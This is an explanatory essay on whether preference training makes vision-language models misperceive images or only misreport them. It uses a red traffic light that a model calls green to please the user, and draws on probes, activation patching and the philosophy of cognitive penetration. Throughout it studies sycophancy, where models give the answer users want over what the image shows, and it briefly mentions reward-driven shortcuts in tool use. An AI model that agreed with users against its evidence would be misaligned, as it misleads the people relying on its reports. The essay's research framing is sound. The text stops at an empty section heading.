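# Does preference training distort what multimodal models perceive, or only what they say?

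## How a multimodal model turns an image into words, and where training could distort it

A multimodal model, often called a vision-language model, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers finish training these models partly on judgements of which answers are better, and people often like answers that agree with them. Such training might therefore teach a model to misread images, or only to misreport images it has read correctly.

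One example illustrates both. A photograph shows a red traffic light, the user says the light is green, and the model agrees.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same example, a model that calls a red light green, but without a user pushing for that answer. Models do give in to such pressure. According to the review of earlier work in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), Li and colleagues built a benchmark to test this in 2024 and found that models revise correct answers about images when a user pressures them. This is usually called sycophancy, which means giving the answer a user seems to want instead of the one the evidence supports.

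The model could have gone wrong in three ways. In a failure of encoding, it represents the wrong colour or no colour at all, so nothing in its internal activity marks the light as red. In a failure of use, it encodes red, but that information never affects the answer. In a failure of reporting, the information does make the right word more likely, but something else has a stronger influence on the word the model chooses. The user reads the same wrong word in each case, but the repairs differ. Veikherman and colleagues, who separate missing evidence from unused evidence, argue that missing evidence calls for a better encoder and unused evidence for better ways of locating and routing it. A failure of reporting would probably call for a change in what the training rewards.

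### From pixels to the next word

Gemma 4 31B is a convenient example because anyone can download it and Google DeepMind has published its dimensions. It has 30.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to its model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. Only about 550 million of them belong to the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of vectors before any language is involved. Nearly all the rest belong to a language model.

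Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software first resizes an image to fit a limit on visual tokens, which the user sets at 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. The resizing roughly keeps the image's proportions. With a limit of 280, the software shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 912 by 672, then cuts it into 2,394 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder, a transformer with 27 layers, computes a vector of 1,152 numbers for each patch. Its attention mechanism lets every patch draw on every other, so the vector for the patch with the lit lamp can also reflect the housing and the pole around it.

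The encoder takes in no text, so the user's remark about a green light cannot affect its output while the model is answering. If a tendency to agree with the user did distort that output, the distortion would have to come from earlier training.

Next the model pools each three-by-three block of neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 266 for this photograph. Typically, a small learned component called the projector then converts each vector to the width the language model uses, producing the visual tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, these tokens join the words in the language model's input, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, and the language model processes them like any other token. Much of the experimental work on image models uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Its design is the same, but the numbers differ.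 *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists 14-pixel patches, a 32-layer encoder and a two-by-two merge.

Gemma's language model has 60 layers. In each one, attention carries information between positions in the sequence, and a further network transforms what has arrived at each position. The visual tokens change along with everything else, so "visual token" has to cover their later states as well as the vectors that first came in. (Whether the user's words can alter them on the way depends on whether the text comes before or after the image.) After the last layer the model computes a score $z_w$ for every entry $w$ in a vocabulary of about 262,000, and turns the scores into probabilities:

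$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The software draws one entry, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. A word may take several entries, but "red" and "green" are short enough to treat as one each. If "red" has a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, then under the sampling settings Google DeepMind recommends, about one answer in ten will be "green" even when nobody pushes for it, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of anything. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as Gemma can, each word becomes input for the words after it, so an early mistake can affect more of the output.

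Some errors arise when the image is resized, before any learned part of the model runs. If the lamp is 60 pixels across in the original photograph, it shrinks to about 14 pixels at a budget of 280, less than the width of one patch, and to about 27 at a budget of 1,120. The budget can have a large effect on real tasks. On InfographicVQA, a set of questions about dense charts and posters, Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 31B scores 82.8 at the lower budget and 92.0 at the higher. An experimenter therefore has to rule out the budget setting as the cause of an apparent perception error before attributing it to preference training.

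Some models don't keep these parts separate. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns each square of 48 by 48 pixels into a visual token, and the language model does the rest of the visual processing. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares several such arrangements, including encoders that are frozen after pretraining, encoders that continue to learn, and vision-only modules inside the language model. In Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, features from three depths of the encoder go into the first three layers of the language model. Encoding, use and reporting are therefore three things a model can do well or badly with a piece of evidence, rather than names for components such as the vision encoder and the language model. In some designs, all three happen in the same network.

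### What separates unused evidence from overruled evidence

The border between use and reporting is the slippery one, and the scores help to fix it. The log-odds of "red" against "green" are just the difference between two scores:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{red})}{p(\text{green})} = z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{green}}$$

Suppose we swap in a second photograph, identical except that the lamp is green, and keep the user's remark the same. If the model fails at encoding, the swap makes no difference to its internal states that any later layer could detect. If it fails at use, the states differ but the log-odds of "red" over "green" don't change. If it fails at reporting, the log-odds change, but not enough. For example, if the red lamp adds 3 to the log-odds and the remark subtracts 4, the total is −1, so "green" is still about 2.7 times as probable as "red".

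Real networks do not add up contributions this neatly, and there is no sharp line between evidence with no influence and evidence with a little, so some cases will fall in between. Still, researchers can run a version of the test. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses blank images to test whether the model detects that the picture is gone, whether the probabilities of its answers change, and whether it still commits to an answer as if there were something to see. The paper calls it "visual sycophancy" when the probabilities change and the model answers anyway. No user pressures the model in that experiment, so the term covers less than it seems to, and a model that behaves this way would not necessarily give in to a user about traffic lights.

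### How developers train these models

Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the models of that name, gives a fairly full account of how it trained Qwen3-VL. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The encoder and the language model each start from an earlier model, and the encoder's had already learned from pictures paired with text. Qwen joins them by training only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trains all the parts together on about two trillion more. The task throughout is to predict the next piece of text. Given a photograph of a junction and the caption "cars waiting at a red light", training makes "red" slightly more probable after those pixels and the words "cars waiting at a".

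Human approval doesn't directly affect this stage of training, but it can have an indirect effect. An earlier Qwen model rewrote the captions in Qwen's web data to make them richer, so its habits in describing pictures could pass to the new model before any preference training begins.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Qwen uses about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only. It also trains its smaller models to imitate stronger ones, using text alone.

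Preference training comes last. With reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can come from people, from other models acting as judges, or from programs that check the answers. Qwen uses programs to score answers to about 30,000 questions in mathematics, coding, locating objects in images and visual puzzles, and a mixture of programs and judge models for more general tasks. Direct preference optimization gets a similar effect by training on pairs of better and worse answers.

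The score depends only on the finished text, not on how the model produced it. If agreeing with the user about the traffic light earns a high score, then any change that makes agreement more likely will raise the expected score. The model could give more weight to the user's remark, give less weight to the visual tokens, or encode the red lamp as less distinctly red. Training adjusts only the parameters that developers have left free to change, which may or may not include the encoder's. The easiest way to produce agreement is probably to change the late stages, since the user's words are already in the input and easy to follow, but the reward doesn't require the change to happen there.

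One detail of Qwen's recipe suggests the same thing, at least for questions with checkable answers. Before this training, Qwen samples 16 answers to each question. It discards image questions that an early version of its largest model got wrong every time, and questions that the model in training already gets right more than 90 per cent of the time. The remaining questions are mostly ones that a model can answer, but not reliably. For these questions, the evidence has probably reached the model in some form, and the model has more to gain from using it consistently than from learning to encode it. This is an inference from the choice of questions, and knowing what changed requires looking inside the model before and after training.

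### Approval and correctness

A program that compares the traffic-light answer with the label "red" gives "green" no credit. But a person who skims the conversation and never enlarges the photograph may well prefer "green", because the reply is polite and fits what the user said.

This second grader can reward false answers without preferring falsehood. Suppose it examines the photograph properly with probability $q$ and then prefers "red", and otherwise goes along with the user's remark and prefers "green". Agreeing with the user then gets a higher average reward whenever $q$ is below one half. Sharma and colleagues (2024) are usually cited for the claim that training on human feedback often rewards agreeable answers over truthful ones. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) cites them for it and argues that the problem is worse in models that must also reconcile the user's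 text with an image.

Human and AI judges don't always reward the answer people like best. Qwen's judge models compare each answer with a reference answer, so if the reference is "red", the judge should mark down "green" however pleasant the wording. The same stage of training also aims at human preferences on open-ended questions. There, Qwen optimizes for helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style together, so style can make up for some inaccuracy. Programs don't always reward correctness either, because they often check other things. For example, a rule that rewards one-word answers would reward "Green" even when the correct answer is "red".

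Rewarding correct answers can also fail to train a model to use the image. If most of the lights in a training set were green, a model could score well by answering "green" every time. Qwen encountered a similar problem while preparing example answers for its reasoning models, and discarded any illustrated mathematics problem that a text model could solve without the picture. It also trained models to use tools while working on an image. In early experiments, these models drifted towards making a single tool call however hard the task was, because one call was enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer and coherent reasoning. So if a model gets worse at interpreting images after preference training, rewarding approval is one of several possible causes. A fair test would vary what is rewarded and keep the rest of the training the same.

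### Perceiving, probing and patching

For a model, perceiving something in an image can mean forming internal states that carry information about it. In this sense, a model perceives that a traffic light is red if its states differ consistently between photographs of red lights and photographs of green ones. This definition leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

Taken literally, the definition is a little too broad. The pixels contain all the information about the photograph, and no later stage can add to it, yet nobody would say that an image file perceives a traffic light. The layers put this information into a form that later layers can easily use. Ease of use is a matter of degree, so some disputes about what a model perceives will depend on how easy the information must be to use before it counts as perceived.

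The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a model's internal activity. For the traffic light, they would run many photographs with known colours through the model, record the visual tokens that cover the lamp, train the classifier to tell red from the other colours, and test it on new photographs. Veikherman and colleagues caution that the result supports a conclusion but doesn't prove it. A classifier that succeeds may have relied on an accompanying cue, such as stationary cars, and one that fails may have missed a signal that was there.

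Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) make this point about their own probes in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, then alter the activity directly to see whether the model's answers change. The best-known method for doing this is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the red-light photograph and on a copy with the light turned green, then repeat one run with some of its internal activity replaced by activity from the same place in the other. If the answer changes to match the other run, that activity helps to cause the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use the information in that place, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

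## What it means for thinking to change seeing

Probes and activation patching can find evidence inside a model, but researchers still have to decide which changes in that evidence count as changes in perception. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over the same question about people since the 1940s. They use the term "cognitive penetration" for cases where beliefs, desires or goals change perception itself, and not just where a person looks or what they conclude.

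A driver in a hurry may want a red light to be green. Her wish may lead her to look at a different lamp, attend to a gap in the traffic, or see red but convince herself that the light is about to change. None of these cases counts as cognitive penetration. *Cognitive Penetration of Colour Experience* (Macpherson, 2012) excludes them by holding fixed the light that reaches the eye, the state of the eye, and the place the person is attending to. Cognition can penetrate perception if two people could still have different experiences because they believe or want different things, and the content of those beliefs or desires makes sense of the difference.

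### The stubborn illusion

In 1947 the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that values and needs affect perception down to its lowest levels. About 300 experiments followed within ten years, according to Pylyshyn (1999) in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*. Poor children judged coins to be larger than richer children did. Hungry people were quicker to read words about food, and people needed a much longer look to recognize a black ace of hearts than an ordinary card. Bruner concluded that perception is a kind of problem solving, in which the senses supply some of the clues, while needs, expectations and beliefs supply the rest. This movement, known as the New Look, left no real boundary between perceiving and thinking. Philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn cited its experiments to argue that scientists with different theories see different things in the same apparatus, which would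 make observation an unreliable way to choose between theories.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that vision has to rely on assumptions, because the pattern of light on a retina fits many possible scenes. But in *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) pointed out that the New Look conclusion also needs the premise that vision can draw on all of a person's beliefs, or on arbitrarily many of them. His main evidence against that premise was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in arrowheads. On one line the heads fold back over the shaft, as on an ordinary double-headed arrow, and on the other they splay outwards. The line with splayed heads looks longer, even after you have measured both.

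In the textbook explanation of the illusion, vision treats the ordinary arrow as the outside corner of a box, jutting towards the viewer, and the splayed one as the inside corner of a room, further away. If two lines cast images of the same size, the more distant one must be longer. Vision doesn't use the viewer's knowledge that the drawing is flat and the lines are equal, although its use of background information about corners and distance might seem to favour Bruner.

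Fodor explained the combination with modules, which are specialized mental mechanisms. Modules are informationally encapsulated, meaning that they make inferences, but only from their own limited store of information. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor had called this perhaps the most important aspect of modularity. He wrote there that the evidence available to perception includes "considerably less than the organism may know" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*). His example is a mechanism for recognizing spoken sentences that uses only the sound and the grammar of the language. If it also used the listener's expectations, the listener would tend to hear whatever they expected, and the mechanism would be least reliable when something surprising happened.

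On this view, how things look can differ from what a person believes. Modules make one line look longer, and the person rejects that appearance after weighing it against everything else she knows. A multimodal model that encodes a lamp as red but then accepts the user's claim that it is green would be rejecting a correct appearance. In Fodor's terms, the error would be in its belief rather than its observation.

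I̶llusions prove less than this argument may suggest.

Macpherson notes that one case of a belief failing to affect an experience can't show that beliefs never affect experiences. At most, it shows that experiences don't respond to beliefs the way other beliefs do. The Müller-Lyer lines are also printed sharply and viewed at leisure, and a belief might have more influence when an image is blurry or seen only briefly.

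### Which influences count

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, defended the narrower thesis that early vision does not draw on what a person knows. By early vision he meant the part of the visual system that works out the shapes and surfaces in front of a person, before the person recognizes anything. Cognition can direct attention before early vision operates, and it can help to identify things afterwards. For example, you may use anything you know about Ms Jones to recognize her, including where she is likely to be, but Pylyshyn argued that early vision uses none of that knowledge to compute the shape of her face.

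His criterion for penetration is that a system's output must depend on beliefs and goals "in a semantically coherent way", meaning that the change bears some logical relation to what the person believes or wants. Macpherson illustrates this with a student who remembers that she has an exam, becomes stressed, gets a migraine and sees flashing lights. Her belief has changed her experience, but the flashing lights bear no logical relation to what she believes.

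The same criterion separates two effects that a user's remark might have on a multimodal model. The words "the light is green" might push the visual tokens for a red lamp towards the states that green lamps normally produce, which would be semantically coherent. Alternatively, any long remark, on any subject, might make all the visual tokens a little noisier. The model might then get the colour wrong just as often, but the remark would have acted like the migraine. A researcher can't distinguish these effects by measuring a drop in accuracy or by using a probe that detects only "less red". The researcher has to vary the remark's content and check whether the representation changes to match.

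Attention is a harder case. Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, argued that people can make an ambiguous drawing flip between two interpretations, such as a duck and a rabbit, by changing their assumptions about it. Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answered that they do it by changing where they look. He added that you can raise your heart rate by deciding to touch your toes a hundred times, but that doesn't mean your decisions control your heart directly. Pylyshyn gives a similar account of the experts who sort day-old chicks by sex, a skill that takes years to acquire. They had mostly learned, without realizing it, where to look and which features to compare, and novices who were told this quickly became experts.

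However, the human definition's requirement that attention be held fixed doesn't transfer cleanly to a transformer. Information moves between positions only through attention, so holding it fixed would stop most of the visual processing inside the language model. In *Attention and Encapsulation*, Quilty-Dunn treats encapsulation as a question of which information a system can access, which suggests a workable substitute. A remark may change which visual tokens the model draws on or what those tokens contain. Only the second effect looks like penetration, though the two could be hard to separate after several layers of mixing.

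Even if Pylyshyn is right, his thesis is only about early vision, which is less than people usually mean by "seeing". *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary published with his article, objects that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most knowledge-based theories are about. Similarly, an undamaged vision encoder would be only limited evidence that a multimodal model's perception is intact, because the language model does part of the visual processing.

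### The case that belief reaches perception

Macpherson had found impenetrability plausible until she considered an experiment that Delk and Fillenbaum published in 1965. They cut shapes from the same sheet of orange paper. Some were shapes of typically red things (a heart, a pair of lips, an apple) and others were not (a circle, a bell, a horse's head). Participants looked at each shape against a coloured background and told the experimenter to make the background redder or yellower until the shape no longer stood out. They chose a redder background for the heart, lips and apple than for the other shapes.

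Macpherson thinks the usual reply, that the participants saw the orange correctly and misjudged it, is a poor explanation here because they were matching two colours in plain view and did not have to name either. They would have had to see a difference between the shape and the background yet judge that there was none. She suggests that the belief that hearts are red produces something like a mental image of red, which then blends with the colour the person sees. *Problems for the Purported Cognitive Penetration of Perceptual Color Experience* argues, partly from new experiments, that the colour results don't provide strong grounds for cognitive penetration, and that if they did, the timing would count against her mechanism.

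Language is another possible influence on seeing, and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that words alter visual processing as it happens. In a 2013 experiment, he and Emily Ward showed people an image in one eye while a flickering pattern in the other eye kept them from noticing it. Hearing the right word just beforehand, such as "pumpkin" for a picture of a pumpkin, made people better at detecting that something was there, and hearing the wrong word made them worse. They didn't have to say what the object was, so the word can't simply have given them the answer. A defender of Pylyshyn could still reply that the word directed their attention to particular features.

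Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, looked for the influence of language on vision in the brain by comparing brain activity with three image networks of the same design. CLIP was trained on images paired with sentences, ResNet-50 on images with one-word labels, and MoCo on images alone. In four sets of brain scans, CLIP explained activity in the object-recognition region that the other two networks did not, mainly in the left hemisphere, where language is usually processed. Among 33 stroke patients, those with more damage to the connection between this region and a language area had brain activity that matched CLIP less closely and MoCo more closely.

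The stroke results suggest that the influence depends on a working connection and isn't only left over from childhood learning. They don't show that the patients saw objects differently. Participants in three of the four scan sets had to name objects or recall their colours, which may involve language. However, the effect also appeared in the fourth set, where three people mostly just looked. Activity in visual areas may also reflect imagery or memory as well as sight.

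The most ambitious case against a boundary comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions that fail. In the simplest version, what a person perceives is an average of an expectation $m$ and a signal $x$, weighted by how precise each one is:

$$\text{percept} = \frac{\pi_m m + \pi_x x}{\pi_m + \pi_x}$$

On a hue scale where orange is 5 and red is 10, someone who expects a heart to be red would see an orange heart as 5.5, hardly different from orange, if the signal were nine times as precise as the expectation. In fog, with the two equally precise, the heart would look like 7.5. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy therefore expects beliefs to affect perception mostly when the input is noisy or ambiguous, so an illusion can persist even when the viewer knows it is one. In 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark went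 further, describing the lines between perception and cognition as "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". Firestone and Scholl quote that remark in *Cognition does not affect perception* as an example of a consensus they reject, because they find none of the hundreds of supporting experiments compelling.

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block argues that perception and thought use different kinds of representation. On his view, perception is picture-like and doesn't need concepts, while thought combines concepts into claims. Part of his evidence is that infants distinguish colour categories by sight before they seem able to use those categories in thinking. If he is right, perception and thought could differ in kind even if beliefs sometimes alter perception. Clarke's *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation* (2020) similarly argues that cognitive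 penetration can be compatible with encapsulated modules.

Block's criterion is hard to apply to a multimodal model because visual tokens and words pass through the same layers. Their formats may still differ somewhere, but the design doesn't guarantee it. To claim that a model's perception changed, researchers will probably have to rely on what information a representation carries and what it does.

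### Change while looking and change through learning

Knowing that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal doesn't make them look equal. Fodor called this synchronic impenetrability. He separated it from the diachronic question of whether experience and training can, over time, change which information perception has access to. He had to allow some diachronic influence, since children learn the language they hear. But he suspected that it was strictly limited, and that studying astronomy would never stop the Sun from appearing to move.

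Churchland replied that nobody had claimed that adopting a belief changes perception immediately. He thought the question was whether long practice can change it, and that it obviously can. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are badly disoriented at first. Within a week or so they manage well, and the world reportedly stops looking inverted. When they take the lenses off, they are disoriented again for a while. The textbook account of the Müller-Lyer illusion also supports his view, because it traces the illusion to past experience of judging size and distance.

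The lens experiments did not persuade Fodor. He argued that some flexibility is to be expected, because growing bodies have to keep recalibrating hand and eye, and that people adapt well only if they can move around and act. In his view, this doesn't show that learning physics can change the visual field. He considered the evidence for synchronic encapsulation respectable, but conceded that "nobody knows what's going on in the diachronic case".

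*Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006) brought in data that both philosophers had overlooked. In the 1960s Segall, Campbell and Herskovits tested the illusion in 17 cultures, and in some of them most people were almost immune to it. A common explanation is that people who grow up among few right-angled buildings don't learn to read the arrowheads as corners. Macpherson finds the evidence inconclusive. In 2015 Gandhi and colleagues reported a result that counts against the explanation. Children who gained sight through surgery were susceptible to the illusion almost at once, before they could have learned much about corners by looking at them.

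Researchers also disagree about whether perceptual learning counts as cognitive penetration. Practice makes people better at telling fine textures apart, but Karni and Sagi found that the improvement was confined to the trained eye and the trained part of the visual field. Pylyshyn takes this as a sign of local tuning, since a belief about textures would apply to both eyes and the whole visual field. Firestone and Scholl make the same argument from familiar silhouettes. People tend to see a familiar outline as the figure and the rest as background, but turning the picture upside down removes the tendency, even in people who know what the shape is. They would say that in both cases vision was changed by repeated input rather than by knowledge. Churchland considers the distinction between cognitive penetration and other kinds highly questionable, and if he is interested in whether perception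 can be reshaped, it hardly matters to him what the reshaping is called.

For multimodal models, the distinction between fast and slow influence is more useful than the argument over names. A prompt acts while the model is processing the image (synchronically), whereas preference training changes the model's parameters before the image arrives (diachronically). Evidence about one kind of influence therefore doesn't settle whether the other occurs. For instance, training can alter Gemma's encoder, but a prompt can't. If developers freeze the encoder, preference training can't alter its output, but a remark placed before the image may still change the visual tokens after they leave the encoder.

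The effects of training and of users' remarks can also combine. Training might leave a model's representations unchanged under neutral questions but make them more responsive to what users say. Comparing the model before and after training would miss this if all the prompts were neutral, as would varying the prompts only on the trained model. Detecting it requires measuring the representations with and without the user's remark, both before and after training.

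To show that a reward changed a model's perception, researchers would need to rule out the effect of simply seeing more images. Fodor set similar demands when Churchland claimed that musical training changes how people hear. He wanted evidence that hearing itself had changed, that the change came from learning music theory and not merely from listening to a lot of music, and that learning acoustics instead would have changed hearing differently. For preference training, the equivalent is to measure representations as well as answers, train a comparison model on the same images without the preference for agreeable answers, and check whether a different reward, such as one for accuracy, moves the representations in a different direction.

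Pylyshyn describes how a bad habit of judgement could become part of perception. With enough repetition, he says, a decision that follows perception can become automatic and lose its access to general knowledge, and it then counts as part of the visual system. He calls such processes "compiled". Similarly, a model might start by guessing that lights near moving cars are green, because raters liked that answer, and end up encoding them as green. No prompt could then correct that encoding, and the model would score very well on a test of synchronic influence. Churchland had made much the same complaint about Fodor's modules, which he thought would give people a shared prejudice, "a universal dogmatism", instead of neutrality.

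### Whether a shaped perception is still evidence

The philosopher Susanna Siegel asks how cognitive penetration affects whether experience can justify belief. In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2012), she imagines that Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. Her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes this as confirmation. Siegel compares this to gossip. If Jill tells Jack a rumour and he later repeats it to her, having forgotten where he heard it, she has no more reason to believe it than before.

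Some philosophers dispute the conclusion. They hold that if a face looks angry to someone, that gives them at least some reason to think it is angry, whatever caused the look, and that Jill can't tell from her own experience that anything has gone wrong. Siegel replies, in outline, that experiences can be formed in bad ways, just as beliefs can. This dispute matters less for models than for people, because the pressing question about a model is whether its user has gained any evidence, not whether the model was reasonable.

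That question has a simple arithmetic. An answer of "green" supports green over red by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{answers green}\mid\text{lamp is green})}{P(\text{answers green}\mid\text{lamp is red})}$$

Suppose a model answers "green" for 95 per cent of green lamps and 5 per cent of red ones, so that the answer is 19 times as likely when the lamp is green. If the user first says "it's green" and this raises the figures to 99 and 60 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.65. A user who was already 75 per cent sure the lamp was green should be about 98 per cent sure if the model answers "green" without hearing their opinion, but only about 83 per cent sure if it answers after hearing it, because the model then often agrees even when the lamp is red.

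The gossip comparison therefore fits a model swayed by a prompt better than it fits a representation shaped by reward. A reward isn't a belief about the lamp, and the model need not have held any view that its new encoding then confirms. Siegel's circle is complete only if somebody's belief influences training and the model's output then seems to support that belief. That could happen if raters assumed that lights near moving cars were green and preferred descriptions that agreed. Users who shared the assumption might then take the model's descriptions as independent evidence for it.

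Learning can change perception for the better. Churchland thought that observation could improve when people learned to see with a better theory, and what a trained radiologist sees in a scan is better evidence of a tumour than what a beginner sees. Rewarding a model for correct answers about small or dim lamps could likewise make its representations more accurate. The problem Siegel describes can still occur alongside such an improvement. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent on open questions but lowers it to 60 per cent when the user states a wrong guess. Its answers then become better evidence for people who only ask what colour the light is, but worse evidence for people who first say what they think.

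## How to tell changed seeing from changed reporting

Comparing a model before and after training can show that its answers changed, but not whether it now misreads the lamp or only misreports it. Psychologists have the same difficulty because they can study people's experience only through words, button presses and other responses. Firestone and Scholl describe six pitfalls that can lead researchers to mistake a changed report for changed seeing. For each one, they cite at least one published effect that a control experiment undermined. Thirty-four commentaries by 103 researchers appeared with their article, and many disagreed with it sharply. Firestone and Scholl wrote only about people, but most of their controls have a natural counterpart for a multimodal model.

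### A distortion that should cancel out

Astigmatism can't explain the elongated figures in El Greco's paintings, though art historians once took the idea seriously. If an astigmatism had stretched everything El Greco saw, the canvas would have looked stretched too, and a painted figure that seemed to match the sitter would have had normal proportions.

Firestone and Scholl use the story to illustrate their first pitfall, looking for an effect only where a theory predicts one and never where the theory rules it out. In 2012 Banerjee and colleagues reported that people who had been thinking about something unethical they had done rated the room they were in as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but had participants match the room to one of a row of grey patches.

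Suppose the room's true brightness is 60, and guilt makes everything look 10 points darker. On a numerical scale, people will answer 50. But the patch with a true brightness of 60 will also look like 50, so they should choose that patch and the effect should disappear. The same holds for any distortion $f$ that affects the room and the patches alike. A match requires

$$f(\text{patch}) = f(\text{room})$$

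and, provided $f$ doesn't make different brightnesses look the same, only a patch as bright as the room will satisfy it. The participants chose a darker patch anyway. Guilt had changed their answers, but it can't have done so by darkening everything they saw.

This argument fails if the distortion affects only one side of the match. People who hold a wide pole across their body judge a doorway-like gap to be narrower, and Firestone and Scholl found the same effect when participants matched that gap to a second one. Hackel and colleagues objected in a commentary that participants were meant to walk through only the first gap. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked people to imagine walking through both. In the older experiment with the orange paper heart, participants matched the heart to a plain background. If hearts look redder than they are but the background doesn't, the distortion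 doesn't cancel out and the result survives this test.

A direct comparison can also help separate changed seeing from changed reporting. Witzel and colleagues describe experiments in which people adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey, and made it slightly blue, as if a truly grey banana still looked a little yellow to them. Firestone and Scholl suspect that people overcorrect because they know bananas are yellow. They propose showing the bluish banana next to a grey patch and a blue one. If the banana really looks grey, people should match it to the grey patch, but Firestone and Scholl predict that they will choose the blue one.

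It makes sense to use both kinds of comparison with a model. Suppose a lamp's true hue is 10, on a scale from 0 (red) to 100 (green), and training on approval changes the model's estimate from 10 to 30. A researcher could show the model the lamp beside a row of traffic lights of graded hues, then beside a row of plain coloured discs, and ask each time which one matches.

| Matching traffic light | Matching disc | Likely explanation |
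|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | The model encodes lamps, but not discs, as greener |
| 30 | 30 | The model prefers greener answers |
| 10 | 10 | The model encodes all colours as greener, or only its way of putting hues into numbers has changed |

The researcher would first have to check that the model could match hues accurately before the training. A user's remark such as "that light is green" might affect only one lamp, so the remark has to apply to every lamp in the row for its effect to cancel.

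### Judgement and the wish to please

People give larger estimates of the distance to a target after throwing a heavy ball at it than after throwing a light one. The target might look further away to them, or they might infer from the effort that it is. Woods and colleagues (2009) asked some participants how far away the target visually appeared, and others how far away they felt it was, taking all nonvisual factors into account. The ball's weight affected only the second group's estimates, so it probably changed how far away people thought the target was, not how far away it looked.

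A researcher could ask a model what colour the lit lamp appears in the picture, and separately what colour the light probably was, given everything the user has said. If the user's remark changes only the second answer, the model can evidently still report the colour in the picture. If it changes both, the result is hard to interpret, because a model that tends to agree with users may do so however the question is worded.

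Firestone and Scholl prefer tasks where success depends on what a person sees, such as finding the odd one out. To test a model this way, a picture could show eight red lamps and one green one, and the user could say that they all look green. The model would then have to name the position of the odd lamp. The user's remark doesn't favour any position, so a wrong answer would agree with the user no more than the right one would.

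Asking for an action instead of a verbal answer doesn't remove judgement. In a commentary, Witt, Sugovic and colleagues describe players of the video game Pong who judged the ball to be faster, and moved their paddle sooner, when the paddle was small. They argue that the early movement shows how fast the ball looked, since nobody had asked for a judgement. Firestone and Scholl answer with the example of a car's passenger-side mirror, which makes objects look further away than they are. Drivers know this and would correct for it if they had to throw a ball at something they saw in the mirror. Asking a model to draw a box around the green light, without naming any colours, has the same weakness.

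The third pitfall, demand, is the closest to sycophancy. Participants often work out what an experimenter hopes to find and adjust their answers to match. In 1999, Bhalla and Proffitt reported that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack. Ten years later, Durgin and colleagues told some participants that the backpack held equipment for monitoring their ankle muscles, and those participants gave the same estimates as they did without a backpack. Only the participants who had guessed the purpose of the experiment showed the original effect.

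In their commentary, Clore and Proffitt were not persuaded by Durgin's experiment, because the hill was a ramp two metres long and a noisy fan on the backpack kept reminding people that the backpack was irrelevant. Balcetis and Cole add that a cover story creates a demand of its own. Firestone and Scholl reply that such a demand would have to lower people's estimates by exactly the amount needed to make it look as if the backpack had no effect. That answers Balcetis and Cole well, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about the ramp, since nobody expects a two-metre climb to be tiring, with or without a backpack.

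Durgin's own commentary describes an experiment in which fasting participants had a sweet drink, with or without real sugar, and then estimated the slope of a hill. If tiredness makes hills look steeper, the people who got no sugar should have given higher estimates. But among the roughly one-quarter of participants who suspected that the drink was meant to affect how the hill looked, those who got no sugar gave lower estimates than everyone else. Durgin's explanation is that low blood sugar makes people more cooperative, and that these participants, nearly all of whom believed they had drunk sugar, thought the helpful answer was a gentler slope.

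Preference training could do to a model what Durgin thinks fasting did to these people. It might make the model more willing to give the answer the user seems to want, so that a user's remark has a larger effect even though the model sees no differently. To test for this, a researcher could keep the words "the light is green" but give the model no reason to agree with them, for example by presenting them as a sentence the user wants translated later. If the model then answers "red", it was probably complying with the user before. If it still answers "green", the words may be affecting how it processes the image, although it may instead have misunderstood the cover story.

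Firestone and Scholl say researchers must ask participants afterwards what they thought the experiment was about. Asking a model is less informative, because preference training also shapes what the model says about its reasons.

### Pictures that differ in more than one way

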